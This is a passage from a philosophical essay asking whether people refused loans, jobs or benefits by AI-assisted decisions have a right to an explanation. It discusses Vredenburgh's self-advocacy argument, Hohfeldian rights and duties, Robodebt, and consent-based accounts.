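# Is explaining AI-based decisions a matter of rights or of duties?

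## What it means to owe someone an explanation of an AI decision

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or a benefit, and the people they turn down often cannot find out why. Many philosophers think somebody owes these people an explanation, but they disagree about the reason. Some start from a moral right of the person affected and derive the decision-makers' duties from it, while others start from the duties themselves. Still other philosophers deny that anyone has a general right to an explanation or a general duty to give one.

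An invented case illustrates most of the points in dispute. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through a model it bought from a software firm, and the model predicts a 0.71 chance that she will repay. The bank requires 0.75. An employee sees the score and the cut-off on his screen and confirms the refusal. The woman's debt-to-income ratio, the share of her monthly income that goes on paying debts, is 0.42. If it had been 0.36 and everything else on the form had been the same, the model would have scored her at 0.76, above the cut-off.

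The applicant is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns. The software firm is the developer, which builds the AI system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses the system to make decisions. The employee is the operator, who can accept, change or reject the system's output. Each of them knows only part of how the decision was made. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know why the bank chose 0.75. The bank knows why it chose 0.75 but may not know how the model turns a form into a number. The operator may know neither. The applicant could spot a wrong figure faster than anyone if she could see what the bank had entered.

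### Why the refusal is opaque

A system is opaque when people cannot know or follow how it works, whether because of secrecy, lack of expertise or complexity. All three may be present in the loan case. The developer may keep its model secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, a program that informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) uses COMPAS as an example. The applicant may lack the expertise to follow the model even if the developer published it in full. The model may also be too complex for anyone to follow. A machine-learning system derives its own rule from past data, here the records of earlier borrowers, and a person may be unable to state that rule. According to Lazar, such models weigh relations among a great many variables and often lack the smoothness that people expect. For example,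 a higher income might raise the score up to a point, then lower it, then make no difference.

Lazar's list differs a little: secrecy, the complexity of the whole system around a model, and the inscrutability of the model itself. Lazar treats expertise separately, as a fact about the audience.

Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. If the cause is secrecy, the developer could simply disclose how the system works. If it is lack of expertise, someone would have to interpret the system. If it is complexity, neither remedy would be enough, and the bank would need a simpler model or an approximation of the one it has. Two people who agree that the bank must "explain" may therefore have very different amounts of work in mind. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, points out that bureaucracies can be opaque in much the same way. A loan officer who applied an unwritten house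 rule would also leave the applicant without an explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

On the definition Lazar adopts, to explain something is to communicate information about it that enables a presumed audience to reach a justified understanding of it. A feeling of understanding is not enough. The information needed depends on what the audience wants to do and what it can follow. Someone who asks how a friend built a Lego castle because she wants to build one too needs instructions, not an account of the friend's motives. The applicant might want any of several things. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) distinguishes three aims: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to alter future decisions. No single kind of explanation serves all three equally well.

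A causal explanation is an account of what produced an outcome or what would change it. The simplest one here is that the model returned 0.71 and the bank rejects anything under 0.75, which is nearly useless to the applicant. A counterfactual explanation, which tells her what would have changed the result, is more helpful. With a debt-to-income ratio of 0.36, she would have scored 0.76. If she earns €3,000 a month, that means reducing her monthly debt payments from €1,260 to €1,080. This can be worked out by changing an input and observing the output, without understanding how the model works internally. But the figure gives her little help in contesting the refusal, because it doesn't show whether 0.75 is a reasonable cut-off or whether the ratio should count so heavily.

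A counterfactual of this sort also concerns the model and not the world. If the applicant moved a debt into her brother's name for a month, she would reach 0.76 but be no more likely to repay. Vredenburgh explicitly distinguishes counterfactuals that link a model's inputs to its outputs from the causal explanations she thinks people need. Those explanations rest on generalisations about a whole population, such as what leads borrowers to repay, combined with the rules that the decision-maker applies. They do not trace the history of one particular decision.

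Explanations by feature importance rank the items on the form by how much each contributed to the score. If the average applicant scores 0.78, the ranking might attribute −0.06 to this applicant's debt ratio, −0.04 to her short credit history and +0.03 to her steady job, which together bring her to 0.71. For an opaque model, these figures come from a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account that a separate method produces after the fact. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) name the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on cases close to the one in question, while SHAP assigns each input a share of the gap between one score and the average. Brand and Nannini add that researchers still dispute how faithfully post-hoc methods represent what a model does. Even with a faithful ranking, the applicant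 would still need the counterfactual to learn how far her debt ratio has to fall.

The discussion so far has left out people's reasons. Philosophers of action distinguish the reasons that favour an act from motivating reasons, which are the considerations that the agent sees as favouring the act and that move her to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the government may have introduced it because some of its members own shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks. The operator's motivating reason for confirming the refusal may have been the low score, or that the working week was almost over.

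Motivating reasons can also be false. Suppose a clerk typed 0.42 where the applicant wrote 0.24, making her debts look heavy, and the operator refused her for that reason. His false belief about her debts explains the refusal, though nothing justifies it. If the applicant learned his reason, she would see the error at once, so this kind of explanation is more useful for catching mistakes than its subjectivity might suggest.

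It is less clear whether a model can have motivating reasons. Brand and Nannini use the phrase for the data that supported a system's prediction, and they draw on other work that likens feature importance to an explanation by reasons. On the definition just given, that stretches the term. The model gives the debt ratio a weight, but the ratio could be the model's reason only if the model regarded it as counting against the applicant. This objection does not undermine how Brand and Nannini use the idea, though. An operator who knows which data led to a score can ask whether they are good grounds for refusing someone and, if they are, adopt them as his own. Without that knowledge, his only ground is that the system recommended a refusal.

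A normative explanation gives the reasons that are meant to justify a rule or a decision. A bank might explain that it refuses applications below 0.75 because loans under that line lose money on average, and because borrowers who default end up worse off than if they had been turned down. On Vredenburgh's account, a normative explanation must state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, but not everyone has to find those reasons acceptable. A bank can therefore give a good normative explanation of a bad rule. This is part of the explanation's value to the applicant, who can then challenge the rule and the reasons given for it.

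### Rights and duties

Whether the applicant has a right to any of this depends first on what kind of right is meant. The dispute among philosophers is about moral rights, which rest on moral reasons, rather than legal rights, which rest on a society's laws. Even within morality, "a right" can mean several things, and the standard way to distinguish them comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918).

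Hohfeld separated claims from liberties. A person has a claim-right when someone else owes her something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of an employee's right to her wages, which consists in her employer's duty to pay her. A person has a liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, to do something if she has no duty not to do it. Someone walking on a beach is at liberty to pick up a shell, but nobody has to help her find one or leave one for her.

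A "right to an explanation" could be a liberty or a claim-right. As a liberty, it would mean that the applicant does no wrong by asking, but the bank could leave her letter unanswered. Vredenburgh rejects this reading because it would leave explanations to the discretion of the decision-makers the right is supposed to constrain. The right worth arguing about is a claim-right, and a demanding one, since it requires the bank to give the applicant an explanation, not just leave her alone.

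A directed duty is owed to a particular person or group, and breaching it wrongs them. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker 2020) gives the example of promising Stephanie to help her move house. If I make that promise and then stay in bed, I do wrong, and I also wrong Stephanie. An undirected duty is owed to no one in particular. Affluent people ought to give some of their money to charity, but on the usual view they don't owe it to any specific person, so no particular poor person can complain of being wronged when a rich one gives nothing. Some philosophers doubt that undirected duties exist. *What are Duties?* (Cruft 2026) reports Matthew Kramer's view that every duty correlates with a right, even a duty of benevolence, whose potential beneficiaries hold the right together.

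To whom a duty is owed is a separate question from how strong it is. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but comes across an accident on the way and can help the victims only by breaking the promise. Ross thought it plainly right to help. He admitted that the phrase "prima facie" is misleading because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be illusory. The promise is a real moral fact about the situation, and it is overridden only because the victims' need is greater.

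An obligation owed to someone also persists when other considerations outweigh it. *Two concepts of directed obligation* (de Kenessey, 2024) describes a parent who has promised a colleague comments on a draft by Friday but spends Friday at the hospital with a sick child. Breaking the promise was justified, but the parent still owes the colleague an explanation and some effort to make up for the delay. This may be the most familiar kind of duty to explain, but the bank's duty is not obviously another instance of it. The parent has to explain because he infringed an obligation he already had, whereas the bank never promised the applicant a loan, and ordinarily nobody has a right to one. Unless the refusal infringed some other right of hers, perhaps to fair consideration, a duty to explain it needs a different source.

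De Kenessey also says that the words "owes it to her" can describe two relations. One is that the bank has a weighty moral reason to explain, of the kind that promises and property rights create, which stronger reasons could outweigh. The other is that the applicant can fittingly demand an explanation, and resent the bank if none comes. The two usually go together, but not always. If explaining her score would show fraudsters how to forge applications, the bank might have a strong reason to explain and a stronger reason not to, and then her resentment would be misplaced. People who argue over whether the bank "owes" her an explanation may agree about one of these relations and disagree about the other.

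Claims and directed duties fit together in a way that a formula can state:

*A has a claim against B that B do X if and only if B owes A a duty to do X.*

Correlativity means that if a bank refuses an applicant, she has a claim to an explanation of the refusal exactly when the bank owes her one. Correlativity applies only to directed duties. If the bank also had an undirected duty to publish its lending criteria, for the sake of an honest credit market, she could benefit from reading them even though she had no claim to their publication.

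Cruft doubts that even directed duties always correlate with rights. Someone who has received a great kindness owes the benefactor thanks, yet it seems wrong to say that the benefactor has a right to be thanked. Defenders of correlativity can answer that "claim" is a technical word for whatever correlates with a directed duty, so the benefactor has a claim but not what we would ordinarily call a right. But this answer makes correlativity true by definition, and it leaves open whether an explanation is something the applicant can insist on, like wages, or something a decent bank would offer, like thanks.

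Even if the formula is correct, it holds in both directions, while the dispute over whether rights or duties come first is about grounding, which runs in only one. Grounding is the relation between a moral fact and whatever makes it hold, as when my promise to help Stephanie move makes it my duty to help her. Two facts can always occur together without either grounding the other. Ann is Ben's wife if and only if Ben is Ann's husband, but neither fact produces the other, since the wedding produced both. The philosopher Simon May, whom Brand and Nannini quote, calls directed duties and claim-rights "the same relation viewed from different perspectives", which seems to leave even less room for either to be more basic. If the applicant's claim and the bank's duty always come together, what could it mean for one to ground the other?

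## A right that protects people's ability to speak up for themselves

One possible answer is that the applicant's claim and the bank's duty both rest on an interest of hers that matters enough to bind the bank. Kate Vredenburgh, a political philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues this way in *The Right to Explanation*. The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers, contest their decisions and plan around their rules. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

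1. People have a right to a constraint on decision-makers if the constraint protects a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People subject to powerful institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, and opacity threatens it.
3. Requiring decision-makers to give explanations protects this interest better than the alternatives would.
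4. The cost of requiring explanations is tolerable.
5. Therefore, these people have a right to explanations.

### Rights as limits on discretion

The first premise comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who sees rights as "constraints on the discretion of individuals or institutions to act". For Scanlon, a constraint is justified if unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results and the constraint is a necessary and feasible way to prevent them. Freedom of association, for example, gives people control over whom they associate with and stops officials from breaking up a group whose politics they dislike. Scanlon's account of rights is interest-based, like Joseph Raz's better-known theory.

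Constraints also burden the people they bind, and sometimes third parties or the right-holders themselves, so a proposed right must pass a test that takes these burdens into account. Vredenburgh again follows Scanlon, this time using his moral theory, contractualism, in which a principle is justified only if no one could reasonably reject it. The method is to list the complaints people would have in a world without the proposed protection, then the complaints they would have in a world with it. The right passes if the protection can be justified to each person.

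Justifying something to each person is different from showing that it does more good than harm overall. Suppose an opaque model predicts repayment a little better than a transparent one and saves 100,000 borrowers €5 a year each, or €500,000 in all. Because the model is opaque, 40 people a year lose a mortgage through errors they cannot discover. If an economist prices each lost mortgage at €10,000, the harm comes to €400,000, which is less than the savings, so the opaque model is better overall. On Scanlon's approach, one instead compares the complaints of individuals, and a borrower who pays €5 more has a far weaker complaint than someone who loses a house because of a typing error. In the Stanford HAI interview *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), Vredenburgh says the point of calling something a right is that an individual can object that a system violates her rights even if it is better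 overall. She adds that a cost-benefit analysis that ignored the moral importance of explanations might recommend present practice, in which employers need not explain why they fire people.

### Representation, accountability and agency

Vredenburgh introduces informed self-advocacy with the example of Josef K., a character in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* who is unable to practise it. Police officers arrest him on his thirtieth birthday. Nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the process, and on the eve of his next birthday he is taken away and killed. His fate seems arbitrary because he could not have obeyed rules he had no way of knowing, and inevitable because he cannot answer a charge he has never heard.

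Her real-life counterpart to Josef K. comes from Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city began using IMPACT, a teacher evaluation model developed by Mathematica Policy Research, to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

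Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities. One of them, representation, is the ability to tell the people who make the rules about one's interests and values. In public decisions, people have an interest in an equal opportunity to influence the outcome. A bank's customers generally have no claim to equal influence, but they still have an interest in having the bank consider their interests, which they often know better than the bank does. A recent immigrant, for instance, might point out that favoring long credit histories disadvantages people who have always paid their debts abroad.

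Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. The loan applicant exercises it if she shows that a clerk typed 0.42 where she wrote 0.24. Agency is the ability to work towards one's goals under the existing rules, for instance by paying off debts over a year to qualify for a loan. Vredenburgh argues that agency depends on accountability. Spending a year reducing her debts makes little sense if the bank may enter the new figure wrongly and she cannot get it corrected.

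### Why the interest is weighty

Vredenburgh thinks this interest matters more under some institutions than others. Some rights, such as the right to life, protect something people need however their society is arranged. Other rights protect interests that people have because they live under particular institutions. For example, people need access to credit on fair terms only where they need private property to carry out their plans. Informed self-advocacy is an interest of this second kind, and it arises in rule-governed hierarchies for two reasons. First, those at the top have more authority. They set standards and have discretion in applying them, which they may use for bad reasons. Second, knowledge is scattered through the organisation. Senior staff don't know everything about the people their rules affect, and those people know little about the rules.

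Hierarchies can also be very useful, and explanations cost money, so hierarchy alone is not enough to justify the right. The institution must also be non-voluntary. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it unavoidably exercises coercive or manipulative power, or if it distributes goods that matter for justice, since the benefits of taking part are then too high for people to stay out. Within such institutions, she argues, legitimacy and fairness require informed self-advocacy. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to avoid it by obeying the rules. A competition for scarce goods is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out how to meet the criteria.

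Courts and welfare offices clearly qualify, but the bank is a harder case. Nobody forces the applicant to borrow, and she can try another lender. Vredenburgh would reply that where people need credit to buy a home or pay for an education, they have no real option to do without it. Much of the argument's application to the private sector depends on this reply. A reader who thinks an institution is voluntary as long as people can go elsewhere could accept the right against the state but reject it against lenders, at least while lenders use different criteria.

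The second premise is also that the interest is under threat. Vredenburgh attributes the threat to the same power and complexity that make the interest important. AI systems add new forms of this threat. For example, a gig-work platform can automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level, and the more of the process it automates, the more opaque managers can be about the rules.

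### Explanations in terms of rules

Vredenburgh asks what information would enable people to exercise each of the three abilities, rather than starting from a theory of explanation. She concludes that they need to know the relevant rules and either the reasons for those rules or the causes that help them satisfy the rules.

Representation requires normative explanations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sought public comments on repealing its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data equally. Vredenburgh imagines the FCC simply asking members of the public whether it should require equal treatment. Many would not have understood the question, and others would not have known what to consider in answering it. American agencies that propose a rule actually publish a notice explaining the need for it, their authority to make it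 and their reasons. People can then ask how those reasons bear on their own interests and whether they are as strong as the agency thinks.

Accountability also requires normative explanations, because people can't spot a misapplied rule unless they know the rule and why the decision-maker thinks it fits the case. Agency requires causal explanations, such as what leads borrowers to repay. Mere correlations would not help. Even if people with landlines repaid more often, installing a landline would not make an applicant any more likely to repay.

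An explanation needs to include the rules behind a decision as well as its causes, because a lender may reward only some of the ways a borrower can become safer. Vredenburgh's example is a scoring system that uses people's loan-to-debt ratio instead of their debt-to-income ratio. An applicant who didn't know this might spend a year improving the wrong figure.

Vredenburgh thinks that explaining the causes of real outcomes also discourages gaming. A university that knows a ranking counts recreational facilities may build a gym that does nothing for its students' welfare. If it knew what improves their welfare, it could do that instead. Similarly, a borrower who knows what makes people repay can act on that instead of moving a debt into her brother's name. But this helps her get the loan only if the model tracks the causes of repayment. If the model relies heavily on her postcode, she could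 become a much safer borrower and still score 0.71. She would then need to know about the postcode, if only to object to it.

### Why evidence of unfairness is not enough

The third premise would fail if something less burdensome protected people equally well. Evidence of wrongdoing might do so. Auditors could test decision systems for bias and publish their findings, and people could use those findings to complain without receiving an explanation.

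The case of Kyle Behm seems to support this objection. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. About eighteen months earlier, doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but the friend's information was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The complaint claimed that the companies' use of the tests was discriminatory.

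Vredenburgh considers people in Kyle's position whose fathers are not lawyers. Most would never have complained, because laypeople often cannot tell that the use of some feature is objectionable even when they know about it. For example, some employers use applicants' credit scores to judge their trustworthiness, though it is doubtful that the scores are a good proxy for it. A woman who learned that her credit score had cost her a job would probably not know that the employer had used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure of that. If the employer had to give its reasons for using credit scores, she would have something to dispute.

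The example of the other Kyles doesn't quite show that explanations are necessary. They lacked a lawyer, and evidence together with free legal help might have served them as well as an explanation. Vredenburgh herself thinks people should have free experts, so she has to show that a right to explanation is better than evidence and experts together. The credit-score example is more persuasive, because even an expert would struggle to show that a proxy is bad without knowing what the employer meant it to stand for.

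She also notes that Behm's case does not show that employers must explain all or even most of their decisions, because protections against discrimination may be unusual among the rules of the labour market.

### The dilemma about cost

The most serious challenge to the right, in Vredenburgh's view, is to the fourth premise. An explanation has to be both true and intelligible, and these demands conflict. People who act on a false explanation will be no better off, and they can't use one they don't understand.

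Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refuses people with a debt ratio above 0.40 and a credit history shorter than five years. She easily understands this, so she cuts her monthly debt payments from €1,260 to €1,170, which lowers her ratio to 0.39, and applies again. But the rule she was given was a simplification of the model, which scores her at only 0.73 with the new ratio, and the bank turns her down again. A full description of the model would have been accurate, but she would have needed to hire an expert to read it.

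The bank could avoid both problems by working out what this applicant needs to know and telling her just that. But doing this for everyone would mean collecting a lot of data about each person, documenting every decision in great detail and paying staff to write the explanations. The right therefore seems to fail whichever kind of explanation it requires. Abstract explanations are easy for decision-makers to give but useless to the people who receive them, while personalised ones are useful but too burdensome to provide.

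In response, Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free expert help in using it. She draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel's account of three ways an algorithm can be transparent. Functional transparency is knowledge of the general rules that connect inputs to outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program produced one output on one occasion. Vredenburgh asks only for functional transparency. A bank that uses a complex model can obtain it by building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking whether the two agree on new cases. The bank can then keep making decisions with the complex model, which preserves its predictive benefits, and use the simpler one to explain those decisions.

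She offers existing law as evidence that this would not overburden decision-makers. US credit law, for example, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and British guidance on discipline at work calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action. These requirements show that organisations can give reasons without much difficulty, but they are weaker evidence that the reasons are true of a complex model or that people find them useful. If a bank used a simple model to explain its complex one, and the two agreed on 940 of 1,000 new applications, the other 60 applicants would receive an incorrect explanation of their own case.

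### The Australian welfare debts

Vredenburgh cites Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used to detect overpaid benefits, to show that general rules can be enough. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The system estimated this by dividing annual income evenly across the fortnights, which gave badly wrong results for people with seasonal or irregular work.

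Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in total, and nothing in the second half. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. She claims it only in the second half of the year, truthfully reports no income and receives 13 payments of $600, or $7,800. Based on her averaged income, she was entitled to $200 a fortnight, or $2,600, so the system sends her a demand for $5,200 that she does not owe.

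From the demand alone, she learns only that the government thinks she was overpaid. Once she knows that the system divides annual income by 26, she can see the mistake and prove it with her payslips. She doesn't need to know how the system handled her file or what any official was thinking. Vredenburgh reports that public campaigns made the method known, which allowed people to correct mistakes.

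This is a favourable example because the fault lay in the rule itself, which was a single line of arithmetic. In the loan case, however, the fault was a clerk's typing error. The bank's rule might be sensible, and describing it would not reveal that the bank had the wrong figure for the applicant. She would catch the error only if the bank also said why it thought the rule applied to her, and so mentioned the 0.42. Vredenburgh's normative explanations can include such reasons, but the more they include, the closer they come to the personalised explanations she thinks are too expensive.

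Her second argument for general explanations is that a single case often doesn't reveal unfairness. Under US discrimination law, regulators therefore look for statistical patterns. As a rule of thumb, they treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If a firm hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the firm has to justify its procedure. None of the 58 rejected women could have discovered this disparity from her rejection letter, even if it gave the manager's sincere reasons.

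### Free experts

Rules that are simple enough to publish may still be too hard for many people to use, and people need their time for things other than studying every institution that affects them. Vredenburgh concludes that they should have free access to experts who can explain the rules and to advocates who can argue for them. Welfare caseworkers already do both. When Indiana piloted automated decisions on welfare eligibility, people received denial notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. In the past, as the state senator Vi Simpson pointed out, they could have called a caseworker and learned that they had missed a signature or left out a document, but under the new system they had no one to call.

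Even a just society would still need experts, because any division of labour spreads knowledge unevenly. Plumbers live under the same institutional rules as lawyers but, unlike lawyers, aren't paid to learn how those rules work. Experts can also save money. An expert who sees many clients of the same institution can notice patterns that no client could. If many people like Kyle Behm came to the same adviser, the adviser might find that one personality test was keeping them all out of work. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Vredenburgh suggests that each person might have a fiduciary representative for their data, someone with a duty to act in that person's interest.

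Vredenburgh's reply to the dilemma therefore relies heavily on the experts, who make abstract rules usable and so allow decision-makers to keep their explanations short. But a full estimate of the right's cost would have to include the experts' salaries. She thinks this cost is tolerable because experts mostly need to know how an institution works, not the details of each decision, and because an AI system could do the job for lower-stakes decisions.

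### Where the right applies

Some decision processes may be so complex that any simple account of them is partly false. Vredenburgh doubts that many are too complex for experts to handle, but she accepts that some will be, and that a misleading account could give people an illusion of understanding. What follows in those cases depends on the stakes and on what the institution distributes.

The right does not apply when the stakes are low. When they are high and the institution distributes harms or things to which people are entitled, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. A court could not use such a procedure to decide on punishment, however accurate it was. When the stakes are high but the institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations are acceptable. Candidates need not reach any particular level of understanding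 as long as they are equally well placed.

Vredenburgh finds this pattern in American law. Credit law treats credit as an entitlement and requires an explanation of every refusal, while discrimination law requires one only when there is evidence of discrimination. She suggests that one refusal of credit usually matters more to a person than one rejected job application. In the interview she goes further, saying an employer may owe unsuccessful candidates no more than a general explanation of why it turned them down.

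The explanation people are owed also depends on the society they live in. If poorer people need loans to get an education, mistakes in loan decisions do more damage and lenders owe more personalised explanations. If the government made banks use several scoring models, a person who got a bad result from one could try another, and the details of each model would matter less. Sometimes the best remedy is to give people more ways to get a good such as a loan, so that less depends on knowing how to satisfy one decision-maker.

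None of these conditions is specific to AI, so the right also covers human bureaucracies, like the one that victimized Josef K. Officials decide unclear cases using rules of thumb that may be unique to their office, so the official rules describe their decisions only approximately, much as a simplified model describes a complex one. Vredenburgh holds that the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict as the one for people, since computer scientists have tools for explaining algorithms with little effort.

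Fritz's *On the scope of the right to explanation* (2024) considers the boundaries of such a right. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) observe in *Algorithmic decision-making* that writers often give people a right to an explanation only when the stakes are high. Behm's experience makes it hard to say what should count as the stakes. Losing one low-skill job to a personality test is a small setback, as each employer could truthfully say. Being rejected by every employer in town because they all use similar tests is a serious harm, but no single employer decided on it. If we measure the stakes one decision at a time, the people who most need the right would not have it, but if we add the decisions up, an employer may owe an explanation because of what its competitors do.

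Other critics reject the right more broadly. Some argue that when decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go, providing explanations that people can trust and check makes decisions less accurate. Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* denies that people have a right to most kinds of explanation in most cases.

The right is also limited by its purpose. Vredenburgh says that an explanation of why the state refused someone a benefit cannot get the decision overturned if there is no appeals process, and she regards the right to explanation as one of a package of rights that support each other. But suppose a bank's refusal of a loan is final, and the applicant is too old to apply for another and doesn't want to help change the bank's rules. An explanation would barely help her advocate for herself, yet many people would think the bank still owes her one. Vredenburgh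 could reply that rights protect people in general, so the bank must explain its refusals to everyone, including the few who have no use for an explanation. But then the bank would owe the applicant an explanation only because other people need theirs. If the bank owes it to her for her own sake, the duty must have some other basis.

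## A right that rests on trust, consent or agency

A duty owed to the applicant for her own sake might rest on the agreement she made when she applied, in which she let the bank process her data on certain terms. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that an agreement like this commits a company to explaining itself later. They hold that consent to algorithmic decision-making is incomplete unless the company gives people some assurance that they can trust it, and that a company's readiness to explain its decisions afterwards is uniquely suited to providing that assurance. A right to explanation therefore helps to complete the consent.

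### Consent to uses nobody can foresee

Kim and Routledge analyse consent as having four parts: the party who consents, the party who acts, what is done, and the explanation under which the first party consents to it. A patient, for example, lets a surgeon operate on the understanding that the surgeon will do what he described. So informed consent already includes a right to an explanation in advance, and the question is why it should also include a right to one afterwards.

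Informed consent is traditionally seen as protecting autonomy, or self-government. It requires a competent person to choose voluntarily and with reasonable knowledge of what she is agreeing to. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected that doctors cannot specify every risk beforehand. Kim and Routledge think the difficulty is worse with machine learning, since companies use it to find patterns that nobody specified. When the applicant signs the form, the bank may not know which of her data will matter, what it will infer from them or what else it will use them for.

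Kim and Routledge appeal to trust to fill this gap. To trust someone is to take a risk by relying on their discretion, while being optimistic about their competence and commitment. Between friends, that commitment may be goodwill, but few people expect a bank to care about them. Kim and Routledge therefore adopt the view that trust is reasonable when the other party is ready to answer for its failures. A company that asks for consent invites trust, much as a person does by making a promise, and it betrays that trust if it takes people's data and then won't account for how it used them. This argument concerns what consent presupposes, not whether explanations make customers more trusting, which is an empirical question.

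The duty to explain should be separate from the aim of winning trust, because a fluent explanation could win trust for a bank that doesn't deserve it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that the duty is to make people's trust warranted, not to increase it. People can justifiably trust a pill without knowing how it works if trials have shown it to be safe and effective and they know when to take it. But they expect a decision about a loan or a job to be fair as well as accurate, and Cheon thinks nobody can check its fairness if its basis is hidden.

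The premise about uniqueness is the weaker of the two. Kim and Routledge later describe readiness to explain as fitting evidence of trustworthiness, though perhaps not the only kind. The bank could also submit to independent audits, let a second lender review its refusals, or pay heavy compensation for mistakes. If these measures made it reasonable to trust the bank, the applicant's consent would be complete without an explanation. To answer this objection, Kim and Routledge need to show that explanations do something the other measures cannot.

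### What the company owes before and after

Before a decision, the company should at least tell people that an algorithm will make it, because they may not expect that. It can add as much detail as a doctor gives when comparing surgery with radiation, leaving out the technicalities.

Kim and Routledge distinguish two rights that apply after a decision. One is the right of a person whom the system has harmed or wronged to a remedial explanation. In their example, Jamie Hansson and her husband both applied for an Apple Card in 2019. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, stated that it did not base decisions on gender. Raising her limit would not have settled the matter, because without specifics she could not tell who was responsible or what needed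 correcting. A genuine apology also includes an account of what went wrong, which audits and compensation don't provide.

An updating explanation is for people who have suffered no harm and may not suspect any. Kim and Routledge compare them to a patient whose surgeon removes tissue that later turns out to be useful for research. Neither the patient nor the surgeon could have foreseen this use, so the patient should have a chance to refuse it. Similarly, people who had good reason to trust a company with their data need to learn what it has done since, so they can decide whether to keep trusting it. Without the updating right, people often could not discover that a company had wronged them, so the remedial right would also be of little use.

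Either explanation can be generic, describing the factors a model uses for everyone, or specific to one person. Suppose the bank's model were a simple weighted sum, with each item measured in standard deviations from the average applicant:

*score = 0.78 − 0.05 × debt ratio + 0.03 × job stability + 0.02 × length of credit history*

A generic explanation would rank the items by weight, with the debt ratio first and credit history last. For a specific explanation, the bank multiplies each weight by the applicant's own figure. If her debt ratio is 1.2 standard deviations above average, her job stability 1 above and her credit history 2 below, the contributions are −0.06, +0.03 and −0.04, which bring her to 0.71. Credit history is the second-largest factor against her, although it has the smallest weight in the model. Kim and Routledge suggest telling people the five or ten largest factors, but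 they warn that such a list is inadequate if it hides a correlation through which the model discriminates against women. They also admit that many models are not linear, so their outputs cannot be divided so neatly among the factors.

### People who never agreed to anything

Kim and Routledge extend the updating right to people the company makes no decisions about. People who pick out traffic lights in Google's reCAPTCHA test to prove they are human may be helping to train image recognition for cars or military drones, and some would object if they knew. Those users chose to take the test, but a traveller whom an algorithm selects for extra screening at a security checkpoint never applied for anything. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that telling him about it would go beyond the usual terms of service. They also concede that a right held by the general public might stretch the analogy with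 informed consent.

The difficulty is more serious than they suggest, because on their account the right loses much of its basis wherever consent is unnecessary or a decision-maker is justified in acting without it. A parole board does not need a prisoner's consent to assess him, so he would have a weaker claim to an explanation than someone applying for a credit card, though he has far more at stake and cannot choose another decision-maker. If a data broker sells someone's records without asking, one can say that it should have asked and owes her an explanation as a remedy. That reply doesn't help the prisoner, because nobody wronged him by failing to ask.

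### Why it need not matter that a machine decided

The philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen propose a basis that does not require consent. They begin by rejecting what they call the asymmetry thesis, that automated decisions call for explanation because a machine made them. The thesis presupposes decisions made without any human involvement, and they doubt that such decisions exist. People choose the training data and the thresholds, and decide to use the system. In the loan case, somebody at the bank set the threshold at 0.75. Jongepier and Keymolen therefore speak only of "dominantly" automated and "dominantly" human decisions.

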